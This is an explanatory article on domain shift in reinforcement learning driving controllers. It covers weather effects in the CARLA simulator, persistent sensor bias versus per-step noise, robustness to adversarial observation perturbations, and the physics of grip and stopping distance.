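# Domain shift in reinforcement learning controllers: weather, driving and domain adaptation

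## How a learned driving controller works and what a domain is

Reinforcement learning is a machine learning method in which a program improves at a task by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that later actions bring more reward. In a car, the actions are steering, throttle and brake. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018) describes the first real car driven by such a controller. The controller learned to follow a lane in a handful of training runs, using images from a single camera. Its reward was the distance the car travelled before the safety driver took over.

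A learned driving controller can work well in the conditions it was trained in and still fail in others. A car that holds its lane on a dry afternoon may drift out of it in rain or after dark, even on the same road. Engineers call a lasting difference between training and working conditions a domain shift. Domain adaptation uses data from the new conditions to make the existing controller work in them.

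### One step of driving

Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Adaptation In Reinforcement Learning Via Latent Unified State Representation*, trained a controller to drive a curvy road in CARLA, a driving simulator. At any instant, the simulated world has a true state, which includes where the car is, how fast it is moving, where the lane edges run and how much grip the tyres have. The controller cannot directly access most of this state. It receives an observation, here one image from a camera at the front of the car, plus the current speed.

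An image is a large grid of pixels, most of them irrelevant to steering, so a neural network called the encoder compresses it into a much shorter list of numbers, called features. Further layers turn the features into an action, which consists of one value for throttle and one for steering. The simulator applies that action for a tenth of a second. The car moves, the controller receives a reward, and the camera takes its next image. The cycle repeats until the car collides, leaves its lane, reaches its destination, or uses up 800 steps, which is 80 seconds of driving.

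The dynamics are how the state changes after an action, and the policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. Some researchers use "policy" only for the part after the encoder, because they train the two parts separately. Xing and colleagues, for example, first trained the encoder on a collection of images and then used reinforcement learning to train the policy on its output.

Aghdasian, Abdollahi and Kamali Iglie (2025), in *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges*, built two lane-keeping controllers for snowy roads and trained all the parts of one of them together. In that controller, an image-processing network produces a map of features, and a second component multiplies each region of the map by a weight between 0 and 1 so that irrelevant parts of the scene count for less. The last layers take the result, along with the car's speed, heading and distance from the lane centre,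 and produce the action. If a controller has a separate image encoder instead, an engineer can retrain the encoder without changing the driving part.

### The same step in symbols

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard formalism, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s′|s, a), a reward function R(s, a, s′) and a distribution of starting states. The transition function, or dynamics, gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the car got there.

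That definition has no camera in it. A partially observable Markov decision process adds a set of possible observations and an observation function p(o|s), the probability of the sensor reading o when the true state is s. One step then runs:

o ~ p(o|s),  a ~ π(a|o),  s′ ~ T(s′|s, a),  r = R(s, a, s′)

Here π is the policy, and "~" means "drawn from". Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, the sum of rewards over time:

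E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes near rewards count more than distant ones. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

The notation is useful because it distinguishes two effects of weather. Fog changes p(o|s), because the lane and the other cars are where they were but look different. Ice changes T, because the same steering command sends the car along a different path. Fog and ice can occur together, and a single image may not reveal which one the car is dealing with, since ice can look like a wet road. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy may take the whole history of observations as its input, for instance through a network with a memory, and can then adjust during a journey.

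### Learning from reward and learning from recordings

Another way to obtain a policy is to copy one through imitation learning. A person or an existing autopilot drives while a recorder stores each observation with the action taken. Engineers then train a network to predict the action from the observation.

*CARLA* (2017), the paper that introduced the simulator, describes an imitation controller and a reinforcement learning controller. For the imitation controller, people drove around a training town, and the network learned to reproduce their actions from the forward camera image and a simple command such as "turn left at the next intersection". The reinforcement learning controller learned from a reward instead of human driving. The reward rose with speed and progress towards the goal, and fell with collision damage, overlap with the sidewalk and overlap with the opposite lane. In *Imitation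 Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), the controller copies the simulator's own autopilot rather than a person. The autopilot uses exact internal data that no camera could supply.

Imitation learning trains a controller to copy good driving, without a reward. In reinforcement learning, the controller learns from a reward by trial and error and makes a great many mistakes, which is one reason most of this training happens in simulation. The mistakes are of some use later, because the controller has practised in the awkward positions they led to, which are rare in recordings of competent driving.

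The evidence on weather includes controllers trained by imitation and by reinforcement learning, partly because researchers who want to test a camera in fog often use whatever trained policy is available. *Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, reports tests in heavy fog and night glare of a ready-made imitation policy that issued steering, throttle and brake commands ten times a second. The better reason is that the finished controllers have much the same form. Each has an encoder that turns an image into features and further layers that turn features into commands, so a change in the image reaches the commands by the same route. An imitation result is therefore fair evidence about how weather affects an encoder, but weaker evidence about how a controller trained by reinforcement learning would behave once its driving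 had started to go wrong.

### Source domain and target domain

A domain is one decision process of this kind with its conditions held fixed. Kirk and colleagues formalize this with a variable called the context, which can affect the observation function, the transition function, the reward and the starting states, but stays constant within an episode. Fixing the context at "dry, daylight" gives one ordinary decision process, and so one domain. In their driving example, weather and time of day change the observation function, and the road surface changes the transition function. Real weather can change mid-journey, which is most simply described as a move from one domain to another.

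The source domain is the one in which the controller trained, and the target domain is the one in which it has to work. Xing and colleagues use sunny and rainy driving as an example. The available actions, throttle and steering, are the same in both, and the reward depends on the car's movement in both. The observations differ because rain and a darker sky change the image. Xing and colleagues also assume that the dynamics are similar, which they write as T_S ≈ T_T. This assumption is reasonable for a change of light but much less so for a downpour on a real road, where the tyres lose grip. They describe the change as one in the state space because they treat the camera image as the state. With a separate observation function, the states stay the same and p(o|s) changes. In their CARLA experiment, the source domain was late evening, and the targets were a clear noon and hard rain.

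Outside reinforcement learning, the vocabulary is looser. In *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of safety methods for neural networks, Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) found several competing definitions of a domain. Some define it as a set of possible inputs and a probability distribution over them, and others add a rule that assigns the correct label to each input. The survey also lists "dataset shift", "covariate shift" and "concept drift" among the common names for a shift. None of the definitions includes dynamics, since a network that labels photographs does not affect which photograph comes next. Methods borrowed from that literature therefore address changes in appearance but not in grip.

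A natural measure of the harm from domain shift is the generalisation gap, which is the average return in the source domain minus the average return in the target domain. Kirk and colleagues recommend reading the gap only alongside the average return in the target domain. A policy that steers at random would probably have a gap of zero because it would drive equally badly in both domains.

### Generalising, adapting and retraining

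A company that wants a controller trained on dry roads to drive in snow could be trying to do any of three things. Published work does not always distinguish between them.

The company might have no data from the snowy domain and hope that the controller copes the first time it drives in snow. This is generalisation to an unseen domain. Under Kirk and colleagues' strict definition, the designers may neither train the controller in the test conditions nor use data from them, so their survey leaves out domain adaptation.

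Or the company might send a human driver through the snow with the camera running and use the images to adjust the encoder, which is called domain adaptation. The images are fairly cheap because nobody has to label them or score the driving.

Retraining in the snow takes more work because the controller has to drive there, make mistakes and receive a reward for each step. To calculate that reward, someone has to measure how far the controller strayed from its lane and whether it hit anything. Kirk and colleagues judged that the reinforcement learning methods of the time were often neither safe nor data-efficient enough to do this on real roads. They added that safety engineers would probably have to repeat their checks after every update.

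The term "zero-shot transfer" can refer to either of the first two aims, adaptation or generalisation. It means using a trained policy in a target domain without training the policy further, but the encoder may already have been trained on images from that domain. Xing and colleagues trained their encoder on 100,000 images from each of five versions of a simple car-racing game, one source and four targets. They then trained the policy for 10 million steps in the source version alone. They tested it without further training in the four target versions and in two versions not used at any stage of training. All six tests are zero-shot for the policy, but by the stricter definition the first four measure adaptation and only the last two measure generalisation.

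### Why researchers test weather in a simulator

CARLA is an open-source simulator of urban driving, and most of the reinforcement learning evidence on weather comes from it. A server program computes the physics and draws the scene, while the controller, a separate program, sends steering, throttle and brake commands and receives sensor readings. The paper *CARLA* argues for simulation because even one robotic car takes considerable money and staff, and because some situations, such as a child running into the road, are too dangerous to stage. A simulator also lets a researcher send the same car down the same street twice and change only the weather, which is impossible on a real road.

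The first version of CARLA offered two lighting conditions and nine kinds of weather. Its creators trained their controllers in four combinations, including clear day and daytime rain, and tested them in two others, cloudy daytime and soft rain at sunset. Researchers still use variants of this protocol. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covered around 100 papers on reinforcement learning in CARLA alone.

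According to CARLA's *Python API reference* for version 0.9.11, the simulator's weather settings affect only the colour camera. They don't change the vehicle's physics or the other sensors, and heavier rain doesn't produce puddles unless the user sets them separately. An ordinary CARLA weather test therefore changes p(o|s) but not T, so the assumption that sunny and rainy driving have similar dynamics holds because of how the software is built.

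The simulator computes friction, but a researcher who wants a slippery road has to specify how slippery it is. Two recent projects do this. *EViDS* (2026) connects CARLA to CarSim, a vehicle physics program, so that the grip of a patch of road matches its appearance. *SceneFactory* (2026), a separate simulator, computes friction from the road's texture and the depth of water on it. Its literature review found that research on bad weather had concentrated on perception, with comparatively few studies of how the vehicle's behaviour changes.

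The simulator's images have also had faults. *Enhancing autonomous vehicle safety in rain* (2024) compared the rain in CARLA 0.9.14 with photographs, found the simulated streaks far too heavy, and rebuilt the effect before using it. Newer tools may help. *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) announced a generative model that redraws simulated video in other weather or light from a written prompt. This widens the range of appearances but doesn't change the road's grip.

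### Two meanings of "adversarial"

An adversarial perturbation is an attack in which someone computes a small change to an observation, perhaps too slight for a person to notice, that makes the policy act badly. Houben and colleagues cover such attacks in a separate chapter from domains. This separation is sensible because snow can ruin an image, but it isn't designed to fool a particular network.

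The other sense of "adversarial" refers to a way of training and involves no attacker. Two networks have opposed objectives, so each improvement in one makes the other's task harder. In a generative adversarial network, one network generates images and the other distinguishes them from real ones. Adversarial feature learning trains an encoder against a domain classifier, which predicts from the encoder's features which domain an image came from. The aim is to make features from the two domains alike.

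Aghdasian and colleagues trained their snow controllers against an adversary, a second network that interferes with the driving. The car carries out a blend of two actions, (1 − α)μ + αμ̄, where μ comes from the policy, μ̄ comes from the adversary, and α sets the adversary's influence. The policy learns to maximise its return under the worst interference, which prepares the controller for slipping tyres and commands that are not carried out as intended. The blending itself does not make the features of a snowy image more like those of a dry one.

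## Per-step noise and lasting change

Sensor errors that change with every frame largely cancel out over a few seconds, but an error that stays the same for a whole journey does not, and it can keep a car in the wrong part of its lane while the readings look normal. A method that protects a controller against frame-by-frame errors may therefore give it no protection in rain or darkness, where errors can persist.

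### Definitions

Per-step noise is a disturbance that takes a fresh value at each step. If h(s) is the reading that a perfect sensor would give in state s, a noisy sensor gives

o(t) = h(s(t)) + e(t)

Each e(t) comes from the same distribution, independently of the earlier ones. Noise can enter the dynamics in the same way, for example as small gusts that nudge the car left or right.

Domain shift replaces the source domain's observation distribution p_S(o|s) with the target domain's p_T(o|s), or the transition function T_S with T_T, and the change lasts for many steps.

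An observation function is a probability distribution, so it can already include noise. A controller that trains and operates with the same grainy camera therefore undergoes no domain shift, even though its observations are always noisy. If it trains on clean images and then operates with the grainy camera, the added noise changes the observation function, which is a domain shift. This can greatly reduce performance. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulated running robot whose policy was trained by reinforcement learning without noise. The robot earned a return of 5,751 with clean observations and 901 when the observations contained random errors with a standard deviation of 0.10.

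### A lane-keeping example

Let x(t) be a car's distance from the lane centre in metres. At each step the controller reads x(t) + e(t) and removes a fraction k of the offset it reads:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k(x(t) + e(t))

With k = 0.2 and perfect readings, an offset halves in about three steps, or 0.3 seconds at ten steps per second.

Suppose the errors are independent, with mean zero and a standard deviation σ of 0.3 m. The rule is the same as x(t+1) = (1 − k)x(t) − k e(t), so each error moves the car by only a fifth of its size, and the next error is as likely to push the car back as further out. Once the wandering has settled, its variance V is the same before and after a step. That means V = (1 − k)²V + k²σ², which gives

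V = kσ²/(2 − k) = 0.2 × 0.09/1.8 = 0.01 m²

The car wanders with a standard deviation of 0.10 m, a third of the error in its sensor.

If the error is instead 0.3 m in every frame, the car stops moving sideways when x + 0.3 = 0, which is 0.3 m off centre. Starting from the centre, it is 0.27 m off after one second. By then the sensor reads almost zero, so nothing in the controller's input indicates a problem.

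The usual ways of reducing noise don't remove a constant error. Averaging nine frames cuts an independent error of 0.3 m to 0.1 m, with some added delay, but leaves a constant error unchanged. A gentler controller with k = 0.05 wanders by only about 0.05 m but still settles 0.3 m off centre, because the resting point does not depend on k. Engineers often remove a steady error with integral control, which adds a correction that grows for as long as the measured offset differs from zero. It can't correct this error because the measured offset is zero at the resting point.

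Giving the controller a memory would not help either. If b is the constant error, the reading m(t) = x(t) + b follows m(t+1) = (1 − k)m(t), which does not contain b. The controller therefore cannot recover b from its readings, however many it stores. It needs another source of information, such as a map, a second sensor or, in domain adaptation, data collected in the new conditions.

The same model can represent a change in dynamics, though real loss of grip is less regular than in the model. If a slippery road halves the effect of every steering correction, the effective k is 0.1. The car still settles in the centre, but it takes about seven steps to halve an offset, so a bend or a gust has longer to carry it out of the lane.

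### How long is "lasting"?

Many real errors are neither fresh at each step nor constant. Let ρ be the correlation between one error and the next, and let it decay by the same factor at each further step. The variance of the car's position is then

V = [kσ²/(2 − k)] × [1 + (1 − k)ρ]/[1 − (1 − k)ρ]

With ρ = 0 this is the result for independent errors. With ρ = 1 it equals σ², because each journey has one error that never changes. For k = 0.2, σ = 0.3 m and ten steps a second, the values in between are:

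| Correlation ρ between successive errors | Time for the correlation to fall to 0.37 | Standard deviation of the car's position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.10 m |
| 0.5 | 0.14 seconds | 0.15 m |
| 0.9 | about 1 second | 0.25 m |
| 0.99 | about 10 seconds | 0.29 m |
| 1 | never falls | 0.30 m |

An error that lasts about a second does most of the harm that a permanent one would. This controller takes roughly 1/k steps, or half a second, to correct an offset, so the car has time to follow an error that lasts longer. "Many steps" in the definition of domain shift therefore has to mean many compared with the controller's response time, because a slower controller would average out disturbances that a faster one follows.

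### Snowflakes, a raindrop and dusk

Falling snow can act as both per-step noise and domain shift, in proportions that depend on the encoder as well as the weather. The flakes appear in different places in each frame, but they are present for the whole journey and may affect the encoder in a consistent way, for instance by lowering the contrast of the lane markings. If so, the error has two parts, e(t) = b + η(t), where b is the average error in snow and η(t) is the new random error in each frame. The mean squared distance from the lane centre is b² + kσ²/(2 − k), where σ is now the standard deviation of η, and averaging over frames reduces only the second term.

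A raindrop that stays on the lens is easier to classify, because it lands at random but its effect then persists. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library and benchmark for reinforcement learning under disturbances, has separate settings for noise that takes a new value at every step and for a sensor bias that keeps one value for an episode. The raindrop resembles the bias. Across a thousand trips, the drops may land evenly on the left and right of the lens, so that the average error is zero even though each car drives off centre for its whole trip. A test that reported only the average offset over all trips would miss this.

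At dusk the observation function changes continuously but slowly. Suppose fading light increases the error in the lane reading from zero to 0.3 m over half an hour. In the lane model, the car follows the growing error with a lag of less than a tenth of a millimetre. The simplest approach is to treat dusk as a long series of domains, each lasting much longer than the controller takes to respond. Consecutive frames differ so little that an alarm comparing each frame with the previous one would probably not go off.

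An attacker who alters every frame resembles noise in that the disturbance can change at each step, but the attacker chooses it. If the attacker can shift the reading by at most 0.3 m in either direction, no sequence of choices can push the car more than 0.3 m from the centre. The worst attack in this small model is a constant error, since adding 0.3 m in the same direction at every step moves the car towards that limit.

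### The state-adversarial decision process

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general model of such attacks. It adds to the Markov decision process a set B(s) of false states that an attacker may show the policy when the true state is s. The attacker is a function ν that picks one state from this set. The policy acts on ν(s), but the environment still transitions from s. The paper's example is a car that plans its route from its GPS position and hits a wall because the position is slightly wrong.

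For a fixed policy, the value of a state under the strongest attacker satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a)[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The equation uses the false state ŝ only in the policy and the true state s in the dynamics. Applying it repeatedly converges, so an engineer who knows the dynamics can calculate how much an attacker could degrade a given policy's performance.

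Finding the best policy is harder. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but Zhang and colleagues prove that this is not guaranteed under attack. In their three-state example, the attacker makes each state look like another. The policy that would be best without an attacker then earns nothing, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected and still earns some reward. They also prove that there may be no memoryless policy that is best in every state.

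What they offer instead is a limit on the damage. The largest loss of value is at most

α × max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)),  with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] max|R|

where D is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the policy chooses its actions identically in s and ŝ and 1 when the choices never coincide. This suggests a training method: penalise the policy for acting differently in states that an attacker could swap. As a guarantee the bound is weak. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, while α is about 19,800. The bound tells an engineer something new only if D stays below about 0.005.

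Their proofs assume that the attacker ν depends only on the current state and does not change over time. By the definitions above, such an attacker is a lasting change to the observation function, and so a kind of domain shift. If B(s) contained the image of a foggy road, a policy with a good worst-case value would also cope with fog, but the sets used in practice are much too small. When Chen and colleagues trained policies for a simple racing game in this way, they let the attacker change each pixel by 8 levels out of 255, and fog can change a pixel by far more.

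The state-adversarial model also leaves the dynamics unchanged, so it would fit a car with a corrupted camera image but not a car on ice. The car on ice would need a robust Markov decision process, which covers uncertain dynamics. There the goal is to find the policy with the best return under the worst transition function in a given set. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing the two models, since researchers call both "robust reinforcement learning".

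### Plain image changes against computed attacks

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested whether policies are fragile only to carefully computed attacks. Korkmaz trained the policies by reinforcement learning to play Atari video games from the screen image. The computed attack searched for the smallest change to the frame that would alter the policy's action. Korkmaz also tested image changes that required no knowledge of the policy: changes in brightness and contrast, blurring, rotation by a few degrees, shifts of a pixel or two, slight changes in perspective, and compression artefacts.

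Korkmaz measured harm as the fall in score divided by the largest possible fall, so 0 means no harm and 1 means the lowest score the game allows. The averages over ten runs for the attack and three of the plain changes were:

| Game | Computed attack | Brightness and contrast | Blur | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| JamesBond | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
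| Pong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Riverraid | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| TimePilot | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The plain changes did about as much harm as the attack, and more in JamesBond, although results for JamesBond and TimePilot varied a lot between runs. Each change had one setting per game, such as a rotation of 1.4 degrees in BankHeist, so it was a lasting change to the observation function.

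The size of the changes depends on the measure. Korkmaz used a perceptual distance, which compares two images by their effect on an image-recognition network and roughly matches human judgement. By this measure, the brightness and rotation changes were smaller than the attack in all five games, but the blur was larger in two. But the brightness setting for Riverraid multiplied each pixel value by 2.4 and subtracted 275. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, that turns everything darker than about 115 black, which a player would surely notice.

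### Policies trained against attacks

Korkmaz then applied the same plain changes to policies trained to withstand attacks, including some trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty, and compared them with ordinary policies in two games, BankHeist and Pong. At the settings from the first experiment, nearly every policy collapsed regardless of its training, so most of those results can't be used to tell which kind was more fragile. The clearest difference was in BankHeist, where blur did almost no harm to the policy trained with the penalty (0.003) but ruined the ordinary one (0.983).

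The evidence against attack training comes from milder settings. Korkmaz varied the strength of each change and found ranges in which the attack-trained policies failed and the ordinary ones did not. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel value made the attack-trained policies fail almost completely, while the ordinary policy performed nearly as well as before. An increase of 20 on a scale of 255 is modest, and a passing cloud could plausibly cause it.

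Korkmaz attributes this to the scale of the detail each disturbance affects. Computed attacks mostly add fine, pixel-sized patterns, while brightness changes affect broad areas of the image. A policy trained to ignore fine patterns can become more sensitive to broad ones. If this is right, attack training could make driving policies more fragile at dusk or in thin fog, which also change broad areas. But the blur result shows that attack training can help with some lasting changes, so the added fragility is limited to particular changes at particular strengths.

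Attack-trained policies are also still vulnerable to some attacks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021), a perturbation computed for an ordinary policy in the game CrazyClimber lowered the scores of attack-trained policies by 54.6% in RoadRunner and 65.9% in Pong.

### From game screens to weather

These experiments resemble bad weather in that the disturbance lasts and does not depend on the policy. That similarity is important, but they differ in most other respects. An Atari screen is a flat picture with fixed colours, so training never required the policy to ignore brightness. Fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and rain can hide a lane marking completely, but a rotation of 1.4 degrees hides almost nothing and is more like the effect of a knocked camera mount.

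The Atari policies' sensitivity to brightness is evidently not universal. Chen and colleagues took a large robot-control model trained to imitate human demonstrations and disturbed its camera images during a task with two robot arms. The strongest blur cut its performance to 33% of normal. The strongest brightness change altered the images about seven times as much but barely reduced performance. This model and the Atari policies differ in too many ways for the comparison to show why brightness affects them differently.

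Policies trained by reinforcement learning in CARLA provide direct evidence on weather. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed results for seven learning methods from RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark. In the easiest of three weather and lighting settings, one method lost 61% of its return, while another did slightly better than in training. In the hardest setting, losses ranged from 40% to 99%. These percentages are estimates because Wibowo and colleagues read the training returns off published graphs.

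The method that lost 40% also started with the lowest return, 38 against about 90 for most of the others. In the hardest weather its return was 23, while a method that lost 51% had a return of 45. A smaller percentage loss therefore doesn't always mean a higher return, which is the problem with the generalisation gap that Kirk and colleagues pointed out.

The Atari work shows that a policy can play well and still depend on image details that a person would ignore, but it provides no way to predict how much return a driving policy would lose in a given snowfall.

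### Are noise and shift separate kinds?

One could object that noise and domain shift differ only in degree. Wibowo and colleagues' taxonomy seems to support this. It divides one step of reinforcement learning into five components, any of which can change: the distribution of starting states, the observation mechanism, the way the hardware carries out the policy, the dynamics and the reward. It lists noise under the observation mechanism, together with changes in sensing and resolution, so sensor noise and a smeared lens would be changes to the same component.

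This objection fits weather less neatly, because Wibowo and colleagues treat the weather in CARLA as part of the starting state, since the simulator fixes it when an episode begins. They assign light that changes during an episode to the dynamics. The classification of weather is partly a matter of convention, since the images are the same whichever one is used. If the state includes the weather, the same observation function applies in all weathers and only the state differs. If the weather is a fixed background condition, as in Kirk and colleagues' scheme, each weather has its own observation function.

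The taxonomy's second axis is when the change occurs. A component can change between training and use, during continuing use, or both. A change counts only if the rule that generates the data differs. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that move one cell at every step. The scene differs each time, but the rule stays the same, so there is no shift. There would be a shift if the obstacles started to move two cells at a time. Similarly, the arrival of snow is a shift, but noise from a familiar camera is not, however much the readings vary.

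That answers much of the objection but not all of it. Noise that first appears after training and a constant bias that appears at the same moment have the same place on both axes, but the noise takes a new value at each step while the bias keeps its old one. In the lane model, the noise made the vehicle wander by 0.10 m, while the bias made it settle 0.3 m off centre. Chen and colleagues record how long each value lasts separately for every disturbance and call this the resampling rule. A full description of a disturbance needs the component, the time of the change, and how long each value lasts.

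Wibowo and colleagues point out another difficulty. Suppose a robot starts on the left of a room in 70% of trials, and its camera reports the side correctly. Later it starts on the left in only 30% of trials, but someone has mirrored the camera, so it still sees "left" 70% of the time. The robot cannot detect the two changes from these observations alone, only by moving and seeing the picture shift the wrong way.

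### Measuring recovery

For controllers that go on learning after a change, Wibowo and colleagues propose a shift adaptation score between 0 and 1:

SAS = √(Z_final × Z_end) / [1 + (T_rec/H)(1 − Δ_rec)(1 − Z_end)]

Z_end is performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, at the end of a test window of length H. T_rec is the time performance takes to return to a chosen target, and Δ_rec is its rise from the lowest point to the end. Z_final is the average performance after the change, moved partway towards the average before the change.

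They tested the score on three standard reinforcement learning algorithms in a grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal past obstacles. After 250 episodes they shifted the agent's view by one cell in each direction and left it that way, much like the constant error in the lane example. The success rate of one algorithm, DQN, fell from 96% to an average of 44% over the next 150 episodes and ended at 61%, for a score of 0.53. Another, PPO, scored 0.73. When they instead changed the dynamics by making the obstacles move, DQN scored higher, with 0.84 to PPO's 0.39. They did only five runs of each, and the results varied considerably between runs.

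The adjustment in Z_final gives a controller that did better before the change a higher score for the same performance afterwards, so a larger drop in performance can raise the score. The score also measures retraining, which domain adaptation is meant to avoid.

### Does a method's intended target predict its strengths?

Developers usually design a robust method for one kind of disturbance, and an engineer might choose a method by the disturbance it was designed for. To check how well this works, Chen and colleagues compared 14 robust and 6 standard reinforcement learning methods in a study published in October 2026. They tested the methods under 220 disturbances, mainly changes to physical properties such as gravity, friction and motor strength. The tasks mostly involved simulated robots but included a racing game. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, robust methods scored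 10.3 points higher than standard ones under the mildest disturbances and 5.1 points higher under the strongest.

A second set of tests, on a simulated one-legged hopping robot, separated disturbances by where they entered. Among methods that learn by interacting with the simulator, DR-SAC came first under changed dynamics, which it was designed to handle by training with randomly varied physical properties. It also came first when commands reached the motors late, though it wasn't designed for that. ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains against an attacker that disturbs its observations, came first for both disturbed observations and disturbed actions. Among methods that learn from fixed recordings, the best method varied with the type of disturbance.

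Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's intended target does not reliably predict where it does best. In their results for the interactive methods, however, both leaders won in the category they were built for. An engineer who went by the intended target would have chosen well in those two categories but would have had no guidance on delays. Combined disturbances, which are closer to conditions on a winter road, were harder for all the methods. Two of the strongest, ATLA-SA-PPO and one that learns from recordings, fell below half their normal scores in those tests.

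All five observation tests in the second set generated a new disturbance at every step. Three used random noise and two used computed attacks. The library can hold a sensor bias for a whole episode, but this comparison did not include that setting. ATLA-SA-PPO's first place therefore does not show how it would drive with a lasting disturbance, such as a raindrop on the lens. Its network retains information from the last 100 steps, which is meant to help it infer a persistent disturbance. That could work for a mirrored camera, where the agent's own movements reveal the error, but not for the constant offset in the lane example.

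## What weather changes: appearance, visibility and the road itself

Bad weather can make a scene look different, hide part of it, or change how the car responds to commands. A single snowstorm can do all three, but each problem needs a different remedy. Image processing can in principle undo a change in appearance, but it can't reveal a car hidden by fog or give the tyres more grip.

### When only the appearance changes

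Suppose dusk halves every pixel value in a camera image. A road surface at 110 and a lane marking at 120 become 55 and 60, so the marking is fainter but still there. The lane hasn't moved and the car responds to steering as before, so the best action in each state stays the same. A program that doubled every pixel value would restore the daylight image, and the controller could then drive as it did in training.

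Suppose a function g turns each target image into the source image of the same state. The policy π(a|g(o)) then acts as the original policy did in the source domain, and it earns the same return if the dynamics and reward are the same. Without g, the controller may still fail even though the image contains all the information it needs. Domain adaptation tries to learn a substitute for g, often by changing the features rather than the pixels.

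Deep darkness, by contrast, can erase the recorded difference between the road and the marking. If the light falls to a fiftieth of its daytime level and the camera stores whole numbers, both are recorded as 2, and no program can use those values to tell them apart. As night falls, the problem can therefore change from one of appearance to one of missing information, although both involve a change in p(o|s).

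### When information is missing

Thick fog can make a road with a stationary car on it look exactly like an empty road. If the two images are identical, no program can determine from the image alone whether the car is there. A generative model trained to remove fog could draw a clear road, but it would have to guess whether to include a car. If most of its training images showed empty roads, it would probably draw an empty one. That could be more dangerous than the foggy image, because the controller's input would no longer show that visibility was limited.

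In fog, as in clear air, the best action is to slow down if there is a car ahead and otherwise keep going. But in fog the controller can't tell whether there is a car, so the best action for a given image changes. Suppose there is a stationary car ahead on 1 occasion in 100. Slowing down carries a penalty of 1 and always prevents a crash, while a crash carries a penalty of 1,000. In clear air the controller slows only when it sees a car, so its average penalty is 0.01. In fog, the average penalty is 10 if it keeps its speed and 1 if it slows down every time.

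Better training could reduce the controller's loss in fog from 10 to 1, but no training could reduce it to 0.01 with the same image. A comparison of driving in fog and in clear air counts both the loss that training could remove and the loss it couldn't as harm from domain shift.

When fog hides a car from a camera, the missing information has to come from elsewhere, such as a memory of the car from before the fog closed in, or another sensor. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, combines cameras with radar and with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), radar can detect objects through heavy rain and fog that obscure cameras. Even with these extra sensors, weather can affect the system through reflections from wet roads, which cameras pick up, and through droplets,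 dirt and ice on the sensors (Waymo, 2022).

### When the road changes

Braking has to remove the car's kinetic energy, ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. The largest friction force the tyres can supply is μmg, where g is 9.81 m/s² and μ measures the grip between tyre and road. Over a distance d, that force removes energy μmgd. Setting the two equal gives the stopping distance:

d = v²/(2μg)

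The car's mass cancels out of the braking-distance calculation. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the car needs about 29 m to stop on a dry road with a friction coefficient μ of 0.7, and about 102 m on a snowy road with μ = 0.2. These figures leave out any delay before the brakes act. Grip also limits speed in bends. On a flat road, a car can take a bend of radius r at up to √(μgr), where g is gravitational acceleration.

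| Grip μ | Stopping distance from 20 m/s | Highest speed that allows a stop within 29 m | Highest speed in a bend of 50 m radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29 m | 20 m/s | 18.5 m/s |
| 0.4 | 51 m | 15 m/s | 14 m/s |
| 0.2 | 102 m | 11 m/s | 10 m/s |

The best action depends on the road, even for a controller with perfect perception. On the dry road, it can brake as late as 29 m from a stopped car. If it brakes that late on the snowy road, it hits the car at about 17 m/s. Removing the snow from the image wouldn't help, and it would hide the visible reason to slow down.

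A controller that has learned to ignore snow can't tell when it needs to brake earlier. If its encoder produces the same features for snowy and dry roads, the policy has to act the same way on both. It can brake 29 m from an obstacle and crash in the snow, or brake 102 m away and drive far too cautiously on dry roads. Methods that teach an encoder to ignore weather usually assume that the dynamics are the same across domains.

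The controller could also detect low grip from how the car slows. Full braking reduces the car's speed by 6.9 m/s every second at μ = 0.7, but by only 2.0 m/s at μ = 0.2. A policy with a memory could detect the difference within about half a second, by which time the car would have covered almost 10 of its 29 metres. Gentle braking reveals much less because both roads have enough grip for it, so the controller might drive for kilometres on a slippery road without detecting the low grip.

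The effects of poor visibility and poor grip compound. If the controller can see a distance d ahead, it can stop within that distance from speeds up to √(2μgd), where μ is the friction coefficient. With 50 m of visibility, that limit is 26 m/s at μ = 0.7 and 14 m/s at μ = 0.2.

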